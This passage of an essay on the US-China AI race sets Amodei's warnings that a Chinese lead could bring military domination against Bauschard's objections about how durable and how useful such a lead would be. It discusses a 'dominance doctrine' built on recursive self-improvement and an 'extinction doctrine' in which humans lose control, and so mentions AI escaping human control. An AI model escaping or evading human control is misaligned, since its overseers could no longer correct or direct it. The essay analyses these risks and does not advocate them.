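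Abiri doubts that there is a lasting lead to protect. He calls giving up safety rules to stay ahead the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and the extra speed makes the country safer. A lead that can shrink from nine percent to two percent in about a year does not meet the first condition. The companies reply that smuggled chips and distillation narrowed the gap and that better enforcement would make the next lead last, but this is untested. According to Astral Codex Ten, America's advantage in computing power was still growing in late 2025, so a lead in hardware may last longer than a lead in models.

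### From better models to domination

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if Chinese projects got ahead and avoided accidents, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Bauschard (2026) objected the next day, in *The Race to What?*, that Amodei asserts this without showing it. Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs drones if China has them, but he wants to know what the lead is in, how big it is and how long it would last.

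To use drones in a war, a country with a better model still has to obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the units and get everything to the battlefield. America might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard argues that what matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. His example is a system that could attack American infrastructure when American systems could neither detect the attack nor recover from it.

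Anthropic can cite Mythos, which might have come close to that in the hands of a hostile government. But such a lead loses much of its value once the other side fixes its software, and it falls far short of dominating every democracy.

The companies' larger claim depends on what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine. In this view, recursive self-improvement turns a small lead into a huge one, and the leader then uses AI to invent and produce weapons until it can easily disarm its opponents. If AI can design and run the factories, Bauschard's list of missing ingredients gets much shorter. China's strength in manufacturing might even make Amodei's fear more realistic, since China already installs more than half the world's industrial robots and could put new designs into production sooner than its rivals.

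The doctrine also assumes that the people who build such an AI will keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an extinction doctrine, whose holders expect equally rapid progress but think humans will lose control. Amodei seems to draw on both. Bauschard notes that he warns that AI might escape human control and then, in the same essay, treats China's AI as an obedient weapon. The two fears are compatible if each is only a possibility, and Amodei does mention China's alignment risks before he mentions its drones. But both become more likely the faster AI improves itself, so the self-improvement that would turn a small Chinese lead into domination is also what Amodei most wants to slow down.

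Bauschard's last objection is that an American lead could provoke Beijing. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Amodei offered to share the benefits to make losing bearable for China, but Beijing has so far responded mainly to his request for chip controls.
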